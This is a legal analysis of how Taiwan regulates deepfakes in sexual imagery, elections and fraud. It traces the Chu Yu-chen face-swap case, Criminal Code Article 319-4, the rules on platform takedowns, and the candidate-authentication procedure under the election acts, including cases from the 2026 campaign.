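# Taiwan's laws on deepfakes in elections, sexual imagery and fraud

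## How Taiwan came to legislate on deepfakes

A deepfake is computer-made audio, video or imagery of a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Taiwan has no single deepfake law. Between January 2023 and July 2024, its legislature legislated separately on fabricated sexual images of identifiable people (sexual deepfakes), false recordings of election candidates, and fraud using another person's face or voice. The first of these laws was a fairly direct response to one criminal case.

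### The Chu Yu-chen case

Chu Yu-chen, known online as Xiaoyu, was a YouTuber with a large following. The Taiwan High Court found in December 2023 that he had opened a Twitter account in July 2020 to advertise face-swapped pornography, using clips of about 30 seconds. Interested viewers joined groups on the messaging app Telegram. They could pay NT$800 for a basic membership with unlimited viewing of videos lasting three to 15 minutes, or NT$1,900 for access to films of up to an hour. They could also buy single videos or split the price of one with others.

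Chu's assistant, Chuang Hsin-jui, downloaded photographs and footage of the victims and extracted a "face model" from them. Chu used DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program, to put each face on a performer in a Japanese adult film. He stored the results on Google Drive and gave paying members access. The court counted 119 victims, all public figures, and found that the pair had taken in NT$13,384,766 (about US$480,000 at the time).

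The trade was already public knowledge when police searched Chu's studio on 17 October 2021. Shih (2025), in *The Regulation of Deepfake Sexual Images in Taiwan's Criminal Law*, a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, recounts that another YouTuber had exposed it a year earlier, after viewers wrote to ask whether she was the woman in a circulating clip. In 2021 an undercover investigation by the magazine Mirror Weekly found that members could pay to have private individuals put into videos as well, but the groups kept operating despite both exposures.

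Prosecutors relied on three existing offences: unlawful use of personal data, sale of obscene images and aggravated defamation. In July 2022 the New Taipei District Court sentenced Chu to five months on each of 119 counts, which it combined into five years and six months. It allowed him to pay NT$1,000 for each day of the term instead of going to prison, roughly NT$2 million in total, and also ordered confiscation.

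The prosecutor appealed, and the High Court raised the sentence from five months to seven on 83 of the counts. Taiwanese courts can convert a prison term into a payment only if it is six months or less, so Chu now faced five years that he could not pay to avoid, plus a further year and eight months that he could. Chuang received four and a half years, all of it convertible. The Supreme Court dismissed the appeals of Chu and the prosecution on 8 May 2024, which made the sentences final.

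Seventeen victims had signed settlements with the two men, but the High Court noted that neither had paid anything by the close of the hearing. In a separate civil case, judges ordered the men to pay NT$1 million to each of two women (Taipei Times, *Pair to pay NT$1m to two women in deepfake porn suits*, 2022).

### Why the older offences fitted badly

When one act breaks several criminal provisions, a Taiwanese court sentences under the most serious one. Chu therefore went to prison under Article 41 of the Personal Data Protection Act, for misusing his victims' data. The maximum sentence for that offence was five years, compared with two for each of the others.

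Defamation at first seemed the more natural charge. It requires an assertion of fact that damages someone's reputation, and Wang Tsung-yi (2021), a lawyer answering a reader's question on the website Legis-pedia days after the arrest, thought it might apply because the videos present a celebrity as really having made an adult film. But Chu's customers can hardly have believed this, since he had renamed his Twitter account "Taiwan influencer video synthesis" (in translation). The High Court answered that such videos circulate for years after the publicity has died down, and that later viewers may not know they are fake. A defamation charge also depends on a complaint from the victim, and 36 of the 119 victims had not made one.

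Shih objects to the defamation charge on other grounds, arguing that whether a viewer thinks less of the woman in the video depends on the viewer's own sexual morals, and that a court that convicts in effect affirms that having sex, or filming it, is shameful. The legislator Fan Yun had argued similarly in committee that the injury was the invasion of privacy and that stigma caused the damage to reputation. The point about stigma seems stronger than the one about viewers' morals, because defamation law has always had to deal with the opinions people actually hold, fair or unfair, and Shih concedes that no Taiwanese survey shows that attitudes to sexual images have softened.

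The obscenity offence, Article 235 of the Criminal Code, protects public morals rather than the person in the picture. The woman whose face Chu used is therefore not a victim in the procedural sense and has none of a victim's rights, such as bringing a complaint or addressing the court on sentence. The offence is also easy to avoid. Under the constitutional court's Interpretation No. 617, a distributor of sexual material that involves no violence, sexual abuse or bestiality commits an offence only if he fails to screen it from people who do not want to see it. Chu put up no warnings. Shih points to a case in which the High Court acquitted a Twitter user who had labelled his page as adults-only and hidden the images behind a click, and a commercial seller with his own website could easily do the same.

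On the remaining ground, personal data, the district court reasoned that a face identifies its owner, that a video containing the face is therefore personal data, and that selling the video goes beyond any purpose for which someone could lawfully have collected it. Shih disagrees that such a video is personal data. Shih's reasoning is that the act gives people a right to have errors in their data corrected, which implies that personal data are supposed to be true, and a fabricated sex scene is not a true record of anybody. On this view, an edited photograph remains personal data only while it is recognisably the same picture as the original, so a face transplanted into another person's film does not qualify, however lifelike the result.

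Article 41 would then cover gathering the photographs and making the video, but not distributing it, which does most of the harm. Shih would narrow the offence further. The act exempts purely personal or household activity, and he reads this exemption as covering an amateur who makes a sexual deepfake for his own gratification, or passes one on, without any business or organised purpose.

The 119 convictions under that article are weaker authority against this argument than they may seem. In the High Court, Chu did not contest guilt and the prosecutor appealed only against the sentence, so the judges took the offences as settled. The Supreme Court then rejected the appeals for failing to raise a proper ground of law. Chu argued there that aggravated defamation, which refers to writing and pictures, does not cover electronic records, but the court held that it could not consider the question.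 Neither court had to decide whether a deepfake is personal data. Shih also cites a cruder case, in which someone merged a victim's photograph with the bare bottom of the cartoon character Crayon Shin-chan. The judges in that case treated making the composite as misuse of data, but posting it as defamation.

Even on Shih's reading, Chu would have been guilty of an offence, since he made the videos for profit. The courts have so far been less lenient than Shih would be towards people who don't act for profit. In 2025 the New Taipei District Court convicted a man who had used AI to make three sexual images of a woman and had shown them to others online in order to harm her. He acted in late 2023, when the new offence against sexual deepfakes was already in force, and the court described his conduct in the terms of that offence. But it convicted him under Article 41, possibly because that article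 carries the higher maximum fine, and sentenced him to four months in prison, convertible to a fine. The older law could therefore be applied to deepfakes, at least when judges were willing, but its description of the wrong did not match what had happened to the victim.

### From one draft to separate laws

Two politicians among Chu's victims, legislator Kao Chia-yu and Kaohsiung city councillor Huang Jie, held a news conference that same month to demand laws with heavier punishment. Hsieh reported in *Politicians urge stricter laws on 'deepfake' porn* that Huang also warned of fake videos "during election campaigns to manipulate the vote". Taiwan later passed laws on both sexual and election deepfakes.

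The Ministry of Justice's draft bill of November 2021 covered more than sexual deepfakes. According to the Taipei Times, it would also have punished falsifying a person's actions or speech in non-sexual deepfakes, with up to three years in prison, or up to five if the motive was commercial. The ministry was also considering a separate change to election law. The Taipei Times described the version that the cabinet approved in March 2022 as a package about sexual images, prompted by Chu's case and by South Korea's "Nth Room" scandal, in which a ring had spread sexually exploitative material on Telegram. The law that the legislature passed did not include the general offence.

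Shih reports that some scholars suspect politics decided this order of business, with lawmakers taking up the matter that had caught public attention and leaving the rest. The parliamentary record gives this suspicion some support. Legislators and parties proposed more than 20 versions between November 2021 and November 2022, which differed even on which interest the offence should protect. Yet the minutes of the cross-party negotiation on the key article record only that the chair asked whether anyone had an opinion and, hearing none, adopted the government's text.

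The main steps came in this order. Promulgation is the president's formal publication of a law that the legislature has passed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 January 2023 | The legislature passes the offences against sexual deepfakes (promulgated 8 February) |
| 16 May 2023 | The legislature adds the use of deepfakes to the forms of aggravated fraud, which carries one to seven years in prison |
| 9 June 2023 | The president promulgates deepfake rules for elections and for recall votes, in which voters decide whether to remove an official early |
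| 31 July 2024 | The president promulgates the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act (the Fraud Act), with duties for online advertising platforms |

The AI Basic Act of December 2025 adds general principles for developing and governing AI, but no penalty of its own for deepfakes.

Huang called the January 2023 vote the "best New Year's gift" to victims, the Taipei Times reported, but she also wanted a way to remove illegal images from the internet immediately. Punishing the maker does not remove the images, and the laws that followed gave more attention to removal.

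### Definitions and penalties

Taiwan's provisions on deepfakes in sexual imagery, elections and fraud all use the phrase "computer synthesis or other technological methods". Article 319-4 of the Criminal Code, the central provision on sexual deepfakes, covers false sexual images of another person made by these methods. The Public Officials Election and Recall Act, whose new text the Presidential Office published in its gazette of 9 June 2023, also uses the term "deepfake", which Article 319-4 does not. The act defines a deepfake as a technical form of expression that presents false words or conduct of a person and can make others believe them real. The fraud provision of May 2023 applies to false images, sounds and electronic records.

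The election act's definition of a deepfake covers only material that people could take for real, which excludes a clumsy or obviously satirical video of a candidate. The wording of the Criminal Code requires instead that the image be capable of causing harm. That suits sexual images, because the woman shown is humiliated whether or not anyone is fooled, and a seller like Chu, whose customers knew they were buying fakes, could try to use a deception test as a defence. Shih would still replace "false" in Article 319-4 with a word such as "realistic" or "simulated", which would bring the two texts closer together. The election act's definition is also broader, since it includes speech and any kind of conduct, while the Criminal Code's covers only sexual images.

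The laws also differ in the kind of penalty they use. A criminal penalty, which may be prison or a fine, requires a conviction. A government agency can impose an administrative fine without one, usually on a business that has neglected a duty, and the business can then challenge the decision. The cabinet's 2022 package already contained both kinds. It proposed up to seven years in prison for people who made or spread sexual deepfakes for profit and, as the Taipei Times reported, fines of NT$60,000 to NT$600,000 for internet companies that failed to keep certain records.

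Police, prosecutors and the criminal courts enforce the offences against sexual deepfakes and deepfake fraud. An election candidate must also obtain a forensic finding from the police before demanding that a platform remove a recording. The Central Election Commission (CEC), which runs national elections and supervises local ones, can fine those who ignore a valid demand, as can local election commissions. Under the Fraud Act, the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) can fine advertising platforms that carry impersonation ads, which use a real person's name, face or voice without permission, usually to sell a fake investment. An agency can fine a platform without knowing who made the deepfake, but a prosecutor must have a defendant to charge.

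## The 2023 offences against sexual deepfakes

The January 2023 amendment added a six-article chapter to the Criminal Code. Articles 319-1 to 319-3 cover real sexual images that someone records or passes on without consent, and Article 319-4 covers sexual deepfakes. The last two articles deal with confiscation and the victim's complaint.

### What Article 319-4 forbids

Article 10 of the *Criminal Code of the Republic of China* (Ministry of Justice, official English text, 2023) defines a "sexual image" as one that shows intercourse, genitals or other private parts, the touching of those parts, or some other sex-related act. Except for intercourse, the content must also be objectively able to arouse sexual desire or shame. A faked nude therefore qualifies even if the woman in it is doing nothing sexual.

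Article 319-4 punishes anyone who makes a sexual deepfake intending to let others see it, and anyone who distributes, broadcasts, delivers, publicly displays or otherwise shows such an image to others. Both offences carry up to five years in prison. A court can instead impose detention (a short custodial term counted in days) or a fine of up to NT$500,000, and the Chinese text also allows it to add the fine to a prison term. For anyone who acts for profit or sells the images, the maximum rises to seven years in prison and a fine of NT$700,000.

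The image need only be capable of causing harm, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that it caused any. This requirement seems to have little effect in practice. In the April 2025 case of the man who faked three images of a woman, the New Taipei District Court addressed the requirement in a few words.

Suppose a man puts a colleague's face on a performer in a pornographic film and keeps the video on his computer. If he never meant to show it to anyone, he has committed no offence under Article 319-4, which does not forbid possession. Whether he has broken the Personal Data Protection Act depends on its exemption for private use, which Shih reads broadly. If he did mean to show it, he committed the offence under Article 319-4 as soon as he made the video, although a prosecutor may struggle to prove his intention without a message or an attempted upload.

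He then sends the video to one friend. This is an offence whatever he intended earlier, because the New Taipei District Court held that a private message to a single friend of the victim counts as "delivery". The court reserved "distribute" and "let others view" for images the public can access, such as an Instagram profile picture. It also treated making the video as absorbed into sharing it, so the man would face one charge for both. If he then sells the video, the seven-year maximum applies. A friend who forwards it also commits the offence, but one who only watches it does not.

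The rest of the chapter treats real images differently, and in several respects more strictly.

| Conduct | Real image | Deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Making it without consent, for oneself | Up to three years | No offence in this chapter |
| Making it in order to show others | Up to five years | Up to five years |
| Showing it to others | Up to five years, or seven if the maker used force or threats | Up to five years |
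| Showing it for profit | Maximum rises by up to half | Up to seven years |
| Supplying the tools for profit | Up to five years | No offence in this chapter |
| Attempt | An offence | No offence in this chapter |

Under Article 319-6, prosecutors need the victim's complaint for the basic offences of secretly recording a real image and of sharing one, but not for a deepfake. They could therefore act today for all of Chu Yu-chen's victims, including the 36 who had not complained of defamation. It is hard to see why the victim of a real video should have more say over the prosecution than the victim of a fake. Article 319-5 requires courts to confiscate both real and fake images and whatever they are stored on, even if it belongs to someone other than the offender.

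### Prosecutions and sentences

The official figures do not separate deepfakes from other sexual images. According to the Ministry of Health and Welfare's progress report of December 2023, police referred 238 suspects to prosecutors under the whole chapter between February and September that year. Prosecutors indicted 66 people in the same period, and two had received final convictions. Eight months is too short to assess a new offence, and counting convictions under Article 319-4 would still miss many deepfake cases, because courts often sentence the defendant under the Personal Data Protection Act instead.

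In two cases where prosecutors relied on Article 319-4 alone, the sentences were very light. In October 2024 the New Taipei District Court gave a defendant 40 days' detention for showing a computer-made sexual image to others, and confiscated a phone. In February 2025 the Shilin District Court gave a man 50 days for sending a fake image to the woman it depicted (Shilin District Court, 2025). Both defendants could pay NT$1,000 a day instead, for totals of NT$40,000 and NT$50,000.

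The Shilin conviction was for letting others view the image, although the victim is the only viewer mentioned in the short judgment. Under the reading the New Taipei court adopted two months later, sending a picture to one person could at most be delivery. Both acts carry the same penalty, but it remains unclear whether the victim herself can be the audience the article requires.

Sentences under the data protection act have been somewhat heavier. The New Taipei court imposed two months for each of the three times the defendant shared the images, and combined these into the four months already mentioned. In a Kaohsiung case involving an "undressing" tool, Yeh Pin-chen (2026) reports for the news site ETtoday that a man who had quarrelled with a former colleague downloaded Instagram photographs of her and a friend. He uploaded them to a Chinese AI platform with instructions such as "fully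 nude pose". Huang Yi-ting (2026), on the same site, reports that the results included five videos and 30 photographs. The man posted some on his public Instagram page and sent some to the victims. The Kaohsiung District Court sentenced him to six months, suspended for three years, with 60 hours of unpaid work and two classes on the law. It also confiscated the images and his computer.

The High Court imposed the heaviest of these sentences on 29 October 2026. A 27-year-old photographer who had taken publicity pictures of bands used AI to make sexual images of five female musicians, then uploaded them. Prosecutors charged him under the data protection act, the broadcaster SET News reported, and the trial court gave him a one-year sentence, suspended for four years. The High Court reduced the term to 11 months and kept the suspension. A further appeal was possible.

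The choice of charge matters most for the lightest sentence a judge can give. Both laws set a maximum of five years in prison, but Article 319-4 also allows detention or a fine alone. Article 41 of the data protection act allows only imprisonment, for which Taiwan's general minimum is two months. A prosecutor who adds the older data protection charge therefore rules out the kind of sentence that the defendants of October 2024 and February 2025 received. The newer offence allows lighter sentences than the older one, although the legislature wanted heavier punishment.

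None of these five defendants will go to prison if they pay or keep to their conditions and the photographer's sentence stands. Their sentences are lighter than Chu's mostly because of the number of women he victimised and the profit he made, since the courts gave him only a few months for each victim.

### What the offence protects

Criminal lawyers in Taiwan usually interpret an offence by asking what interest it protects, and they disagree about what Article 319-4 protects. If it protects reputation, the image should have to be believable. If it protects public trust in images, a similar test should apply, but there is no obvious reason to limit the offence to sexual content. If it protects privacy, the difficulty is that a fabricated video reveals nothing true about the body or sexual life of the person depicted.

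The legislature's reasons suggest that it was partly concerned about public trust. It reasoned that sexual deepfakes may be hard to tell from real images and are easy to circulate, according to the text quoted in a December 2024 article by Chang Ming-wei, a law professor at Fu Jen Catholic University. But the provision does not require the images to be believable, which suggests that deception was not the legislature's main concern.

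In a study of the interest these offences protect, Lin Hsin-ming argues that it is a right to sexual intimacy, based on sexual self-determination. In his view, an offender who shows the fake to others forces the woman to take part in something sexual in public. He says this right explains both the heavy penalties and the decision to put fakes in the same chapter as real images. Lin rejects reputation, privacy and a general right of personality as the protected interest. He also rejects a proposed right not to become the imagined object of another person's sexual release, which would seem to criminalise making a deepfake privately as well.

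This seems to fit the text best. It makes it irrelevant whether viewers believe the video, and it explains why a man may keep a deepfake he never meant to show. It fits the Shilin case less well, since only the victim is known to have seen the picture.

Ku Chen-chung, writing about the draft, objected to the whole approach. He thought the legislature should first have reviewed the existing offences of defamation and breach of privacy, and that a law limited to sexual material merely reacted to the latest phenomenon. He also expected it to conflict with existing offences in the code. The overlap with the data protection act is a similar problem, although that act is outside the code. Lin reasonably answers the objection about sexual material by arguing that sexual deepfakes need different rules because they do harm by being seen, whereas other deepfakes do harm by making people believe something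 false.

Shih accepts a special offence but would redraft it. Besides replacing the word "false", he would treat distribution as the core wrong and punish attempts. Punishing attempts would mainly affect people who try to pass on somebody else's deepfake and fail, for instance because a platform blocks the upload. Someone who makes a deepfake to distribute it has already committed a complete offence. Treating distribution as the core wrong also raises a question about the present penalties, since someone who makes a video and never sends it faces the same maximum as someone who sends it to thousands.

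### Generated images of minors

A separate, broader statute protects people under 18. The Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Child and Youth Sexual Exploitation Prevention Act* (2024) defines exploitation to include producing, possessing and distributing sexual images of a minor, as well as paying to watch them. The definition extends to drawings, audio recordings and "any other item" that is sexual and objectively arouses desire or shame. It applies whether or not the image is false and whether or not the maker meant to share it. If the colleague in the earlier example were 16, the man would probably have committed an offence by making and keeping the video.

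The law is less clear when no real child appears. *Taiwan Amends Regulation to Prevent Digital Violence*, by INHOPE, the international association of hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material, describes the 2023 amendments as prohibiting computer-generated material, including comics and anime. But the legislative reasons for the 2024 amendment give its aim as protecting children who really exist, and refer to Japanese law for the meaning of "drawing". That aim covers a deepfake of a real pupil but may not cover one of a wholly invented child.

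According to Yeh Wan-ju (2025), a law professor at National Cheng Kung University, there were 3,582 reports of child sexual exploitation in 2024, 86% of which involved taking or spreading sexual images. These figures do not count AI-generated images separately either.

In June 2026 the Liberty Times reported that pupils were passing around a foreign app that makes pornographic deepfakes and has no warnings or age limit. Kan Jo-ping, the Kaohsiung prosecutor who heads the section for cases involving women and children, still thought it hard to charge the provider with an obscenity offence, because there was no evidence that the app taught or encouraged anyone to break the law. Articles 319-1 and 319-2 of the Criminal Code offer a model for closing this gap. They punish people who supply tools, for profit, to those who record real sexual images without consent or by force, but Article 319-4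 has no such clause.

### Removing the images

Article 13 of the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Sexual Assault Crime Prevention Act* requires platforms, online services and internet access providers to remove material or restrict access to it once they learn of a suspected offence from the police, another authority or an internet content protection body. Article 7 extends this duty to sexual deepfakes.

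A victim usually starts by filing a complaint with the Sexual Image Processing Centre, which the ministry set up in 2023. The centre notifies the platform and the responsible authority, usually a local government. Under the enforcement rules of August 2023, the platform is bound only once the authority issues a written order. The order gives the platform 72 hours to comply for a sexual deepfake or another image covered by the new chapter, and 24 hours for images of a sexual assault. An order sent electronically normally takes effect one working day later, so a platform sent an order with a 72-hour limit on a Friday may have until the following Thursday. For images of minors, the 2023 enforcement rules of the child exploitation act set a limit of 24 hours.

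The platform must also keep the offending material, the suspect's personal data and the usage records for 180 days, and give them to investigators. If it fails without good reason to remove the material or keep the records, the authority must fine it NT$60,000 to NT$600,000 and set a deadline for compliance. The authority can fine the platform again for missing that deadline, and can order restrictions on access.

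The law is weakest against foreign sites. If a company is not registered in Taiwan, the local government where the victim lives is responsible for issuing orders to it and fining it. If a site publishes no contact details and the matter is urgent, the authority can ask the Taiwan Network Information Center to stop resolving the site's domain name, which blocks ordinary access from Taiwan.

The ministry doubted whether this system was legally secure. In a December 2023 report, it noted that an administrative order must identify its addressee, but Taiwanese law did not require platforms to publish the name of an owner or manager, so an order that gave only a web address might be void. Government lawyers also thought that the act should expressly authorise electronic delivery. In 2024 the legislature added provisions on electronic delivery and blocking to the child exploitation act, but left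 the cabinet to decide when they would take effect. A June 2026 copy of the act in the Taipei City government's law database still listed the date as undecided.

Compliance has nevertheless been fairly high in the cases the centre could pursue. The centre received 1,724 complaints between 15 August 2023, when the duty took effect, and the end of that year, according to its first statistics. Only 426 were valid. The others had dead or missing links, gave too little information or duplicated earlier complaints. Platforms removed the material in 369 of the valid cases, or 87%. The rate was 80% when counted by web address.

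The centre received 1,928 complaints in 2024, 2,478 in 2025 and 1,130 in the first half of 2026. Its figures for 2024 show removal rates of 100% for cloud storage, 91% for social media and 87% for video sites, up from 61% for video sites in late 2023. The lowest rate was 67%, for content farms, which mass-produce web pages for advertising revenue. All these figures include real images as well as deepfakes.

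A removal rate counts only web addresses that someone has already found, and a copy can reappear at another address the next day. Victims' groups saw this problem before the law passed. In January 2023, the Child Welfare League Foundation, the Taipei Women's Rescue Foundation, the Garden of Hope Foundation and ECPAT Taiwan, which campaigns against child exploitation, appeared with the legislator Wang Wan-yu at a news conference. They asked for platforms to search for every identical copy of an adult's image and remove them together, as the bill on child exploitation already proposed for minors. They also wanted limits on offenders' accounts, and wanted platforms to still have to remove an image even if they had a good excuse for being late.

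As a voluntary substitute for matching, the centre refers people to StopNCII, which makes a digital fingerprint of an image so that participating platforms can detect copies. It did so in 1,692 of its 2,756 consultations in the first half of 2026. A site that makes money from such images has little reason to take part.

Chao (2024), an assistant professor of law writing in the Taipei Times, gave priority to preventing videos from being posted, and left open whether Taiwan needs an equivalent of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms generally. In April 2026 the Modern Women's Foundation called for a central support centre for victims, modelled on South Korea's, according to *Rising Digital Sexual Violence* (2026), a machine-written news summary from AI News NQ Analysis.

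## Deepfakes of candidates in elections and recall votes

Under the 2023 amendments to both of Taiwan's election laws, a candidate who wants a platform to take down a deepfake must first pay the police to examine it. Victims of sexual deepfakes face no such requirement, because an authority can order removal on suspicion of an offence.

### From the police to the platform

Article 51-3 of the Public Officials Election and Recall Act covers legislative and local elections and recall votes. Candidates, people preparing to stand, officials facing a recall vote and the person leading the recall petition can use its procedure. It is available from when the election commission publishes the notice of the election, or declares a recall petition successful, until the day before the vote. A recall vote takes place 20 to 60 days after that declaration. For elections, the notice typically comes 40 to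 120 days before polling day, according to Eddy Yen-Ting Lin in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (2026).

Anyone in these groups who learns of a deepfake of themselves on television, radio or the internet can fill in a form, pay a fee and ask the police to examine it. If the police find that it is a deepfake, which under the act means that people could take it for real, the applicant sends the finding and a written request to the broadcaster or platform, with a copy to the election commission in charge. A broadcaster then has two days to stop airing the material, and a platform has two days to remove it or restrict access to it.

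For six months after the request, the company must also keep the material, its usage records and the details of whoever commissioned the publication. If a lawsuit follows, it must keep them until three months after the final judgment. Under Article 110, a company that misses the two-day deadline faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million, and further fines if it still does nothing. The fine for failing to keep the records is NT$200,000 to NT$2 million, or twice the price of the advertisement. The Presidential and Vice Presidential Election and Recall Act has the same rules in Articles 47-3 and 96.

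Suppose a fake recording of a mayoral candidate appeared on Monday 23 November 2026, five days before the local elections, and the candidate went to the police that day. Article 51-3 sets no deadline for the police and leaves the procedure and fee to the Interior Ministry's rules. If the police answered on Tuesday and the candidate wrote to the platform at once, the platform would have until Thursday to act. An answer on Wednesday would move the deadline to Friday, the day before the vote. An answer on Thursday would move it to polling day, Saturday, because the act does not extend deadlines over weekends. However fast the police worked, a platform could lawfully leave up a fake posted on Thursday or Friday until voting began.

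The police have software that reportedly gives a result in half an hour, according to a December 2023 commentary republished by the Taiwan Tati Cultural and Educational Foundation. But only the national Criminal Investigation Bureau has it. Hsu Hsin-ying, a legislator from the main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), raised this in committee on 16 July 2026, as Li Ying-ju (2026) reports for the news site CNEWS. Hsu, who was running for Hsinchu county magistrate, asked what would happen if more than a hundred cases arrived in one day in the last week of the campaign. At half an hour each, a hundred clips would take one machine about two days, not counting the time needed to interpret the results.

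### The offence of spreading a deepfake

Article 104 of the same act punishes anyone who spreads a falsehood to get a candidate elected or defeated, or to sway a recall vote, if the falsehood could harm the public or another person. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or seven if the offender spread the falsehood by showing others a deepfake of a candidate, an official facing recall or the leader of the recall petition. Acting for profit raises either maximum by up to half, so the longest possible term is ten and a half years, and the court can add a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million. Article 90 of the presidential act has matching provisions.

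Prosecutors can bring this charge without the authentication that a removal request needs and without waiting for the election notice, but they must prove that the offender meant to influence the vote. The deepfake clause protects fewer people than the removal procedure because it leaves out those who are only preparing to stand. If someone fakes a video of a politician who has announced a campaign but not yet registered, whether the seven-year maximum applies may depend on how broadly a court reads "candidate".

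The clause also excludes fabricated events unless they show one of these people. In a 2023 case study of AI-made election falsehoods, the Supreme Prosecutors Office considered the fake photograph of a Pentagon explosion that briefly pushed down US share prices that May. For such a picture, it listed the basic election offence, which carries a maximum sentence of five years.

A winner who spread a deepfake would not automatically lose the seat. Article 120 lists the offences that allow a court to annul someone's election, mostly forms of vote-buying, and Article 104 is not among them. A losing candidate could still argue that the deepfake was an illegal means of obstructing a rival's campaign, which is a separate ground for annulment.

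### No removal requests by May 2026

The CEC can count the requests made in the elections it runs, since it should receive a copy of each. Lin urged the commission's open-data advisory group to publish the number, and the group confirmed that the CEC had received none by May 2026. The procedure had then existed for almost three years, including the presidential and legislative elections of January 2024 and a wave of recall votes against opposition legislators in 2025. The count would miss a candidate who obtained a police finding and published it without making a request.

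At least one demand made during the 2026 campaign cited the act. On 10 September the team of Chen Su-yueh, the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) candidate for Changhua county magistrate, announced that someone was paying to advertise videos in which she said things she had never said. Liu Fu-chuan (2026) reports on the news site Newtalk that the videos ran on Facebook and Threads and that the team had told the platforms to remove them within two days. Lin Ming-yu (2026), writing for the outlet Hoomedia, adds that the team showed reporters its evidence and a police receipt for the complaint.

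Neither report mentions a forensic finding or a copy sent to the election commission. A receipt shows only that the police have taken the case. If the team sent nothing more, the platforms had no duty to act within two days and could treat the letter as an ordinary complaint. Three weeks later, Eddy Lin wrote that nobody had ever used the official procedure, though his figure was from May.

The rules on election advertising may have been more useful to Chen, because they don't require a candidate to prove that a video is fake. An election advertisement must state who published it and who paid for it, and platforms must check that the client is not from abroad, mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. A platform that fails to check faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million, or twice the advertising fee.

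Lin blames the disuse partly on the law's narrow scope. It protects only people involved in a vote, and only shortly before the vote, while Chinese influence operations continue all year. His example is a recording of Ko Wen-je, the Taiwan People's Party candidate for president in 2024. In mid-August 2023, several news organisations received an email with a 58-second clip of a voice much like Ko's (Taiwan FactCheck Center, 2023). The voice said people were getting NT$800 each to turn out for Ko's rival, Vice-President Lai Ching-te, during Lai's visit to the United States. Ko's party immediately called the clip a fake and reported it.

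The clip appeared before the legal period began, so Lin is right that Ko could not have used the procedure. But starting the period earlier might not have helped much. The Ministry of Justice's Investigation Bureau announced the results of its software analysis on 25 August, roughly ten days after the email. With a similar delay, the candidate in the example above would have had an answer about five days after the election.

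Lin also objects that the act gives no objective standard for a deepfake and lets the police, not a judge, decide what is deceptive and what is satire. He doubts that the software can determine whether a video is fake, and cites a 2023 video that appeared to show Cheng Wen-tsan, then vice premier, entering a hotel room with a woman. The police could not establish conclusively that it was fake. They put the likelihood that it was at 60%, according to the commentary republished by the Tati foundation, whose writer complained that the investigation had failed to prove Cheng's innocence.

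Cheng was not standing in the January 2024 elections and so could not have used Article 51-3. But a candidate would have depended on the same technology, and the reaction to Cheng's result suggests why a candidate might not ask the police for proof. A politician can deny a video on the day it appears, but one who has asked for proof and received a figure of 60% is probably worse off than before, because opponents can quote the other 40%.

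The case of Lo Chih-cheng is harder to explain by the law's narrow scope. Lo, a DPP legislator seeking re-election, said on 3 January 2024 that a sex video circulating online was a deepfake, according to Focus Taiwan's *DPP lawmaker claims to have fallen victim to deep fake porn* (2024). The vote was ten days away and Lo could have used the procedure, but the CEC received no request.

Candidates may also have had fairly little to report in that election. Less than a month before the vote, Wei-Ping Li wrote in *Seeing is not believing* that the Taiwan FactCheck Center had found only a few probable deepfakes, and that most of the false images and videos it had observed still relied on photoshopping or on real footage in the wrong context. A real video with a false caption is not a deepfake under the act. This explanation is much less convincing for 2026.

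Platforms also remove material without a demand under the election laws. In the last week of the campaign, Hung Sheng-fei (2026) wrote in Newtalk that the government had reported nearly 2,700 accounts to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Threads, for taking part in Chinese information operations, and that Meta had removed them all. Reporting accounts this way requires no fee or forensic finding, and it can get a whole network removed at once. But the company decides what to remove, and Article 51-3 does not require it to keep the evidence in these cases.

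### The 2026 campaign

On 11 November the police publicly advised anyone whose voice or image had been faked to apply for authentication. SET News reported that the police had handled 219 cases and referred 176 people for prosecution. *Tackling doubt and distrust*, a Straits Times article by Chew (2026), reported that five days later the total was 251 cases, and that judicial authorities were investigating 145 of these, with 193 suspects. The later total covers all kinds of election disinformation, including invented polls and rumours of fraud. Neither report gives a separate number for authentication requests, so it is unclear from these figures whether the campaign led anyone to use the procedure.

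Three days before the vote, the fact-checking team BBC Verify and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter revealed the largest group of deepfakes. They found that a China-linked network had published more than 500 fake videos against the DPP within a year. According to Hung's summary of the investigation, most carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. The videos had tens of millions of views, over half of them in the four months before the election.

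The evidence for the link to China varies in strength. Some of the accounts had ties to a Chinese company called Borderless, which Taiwan's National Security Bureau had previously accused of influence operations. Accounts that claimed to be in Taiwan used simplified characters, which Taiwanese people do not write, and many showed locations in mainland China or Hong Kong. They also posted mainly during office hours, which suggests paid staff more than it points to a particular country. None of this evidence shows who directed the accounts.

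Article 51-3 would have been of limited use against these videos even if every target had known how to apply. Lai, who had become president, and former president Tsai Ing-wen were two of the main targets, but neither was a candidate in the local elections. Some videos mocked Lai by putting him in a McDonald's uniform or children's clothes, and few viewers would take them for real. Others flattered KMT candidates such as Ko Chih-en. Only the person shown in a deepfake can apply, and a candidate has little reason to pay to remove a flattering one.

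The third main target, the legislator Puma Shen, was the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei. The most widely shared video put his face on a man taking drugs. A fake photo of Shen with a naked woman beside a table of drug paraphernalia led to a criminal case, which the Taipei Times reported in *Man who reposted fake photo of Puma Shen granted deferred prosecution* (2026). An account on X posted the photo in early June, and investigators traced the account's IP address to China.

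On 7 June a man in his sixties surnamed Wu reposted the image on Facebook and asked whether anyone recognised the person. He put a genuine photograph of Shen below it with the words "Does it look like him?" Shen complained to the Investigation Bureau, which used three commercial detection tools and concluded that the image was a deepfake. Wu admitted that he had known it was a deepfake and apologised publicly. In October, with Shen's agreement, prosecutors suspended the case for two years on condition that Wu attend ten sessions of legal education.

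They named aggravated defamation, which carries up to two years in prison, instead of the seven-year election offence. The report does not include their reason. It could have been difficult to prove that Wu meant to affect a vote almost six months away. Candidate registration had also not yet opened in June, so a defence lawyer could have argued that Shen was not a "candidate". Prosecutors were still investigating who made the image.

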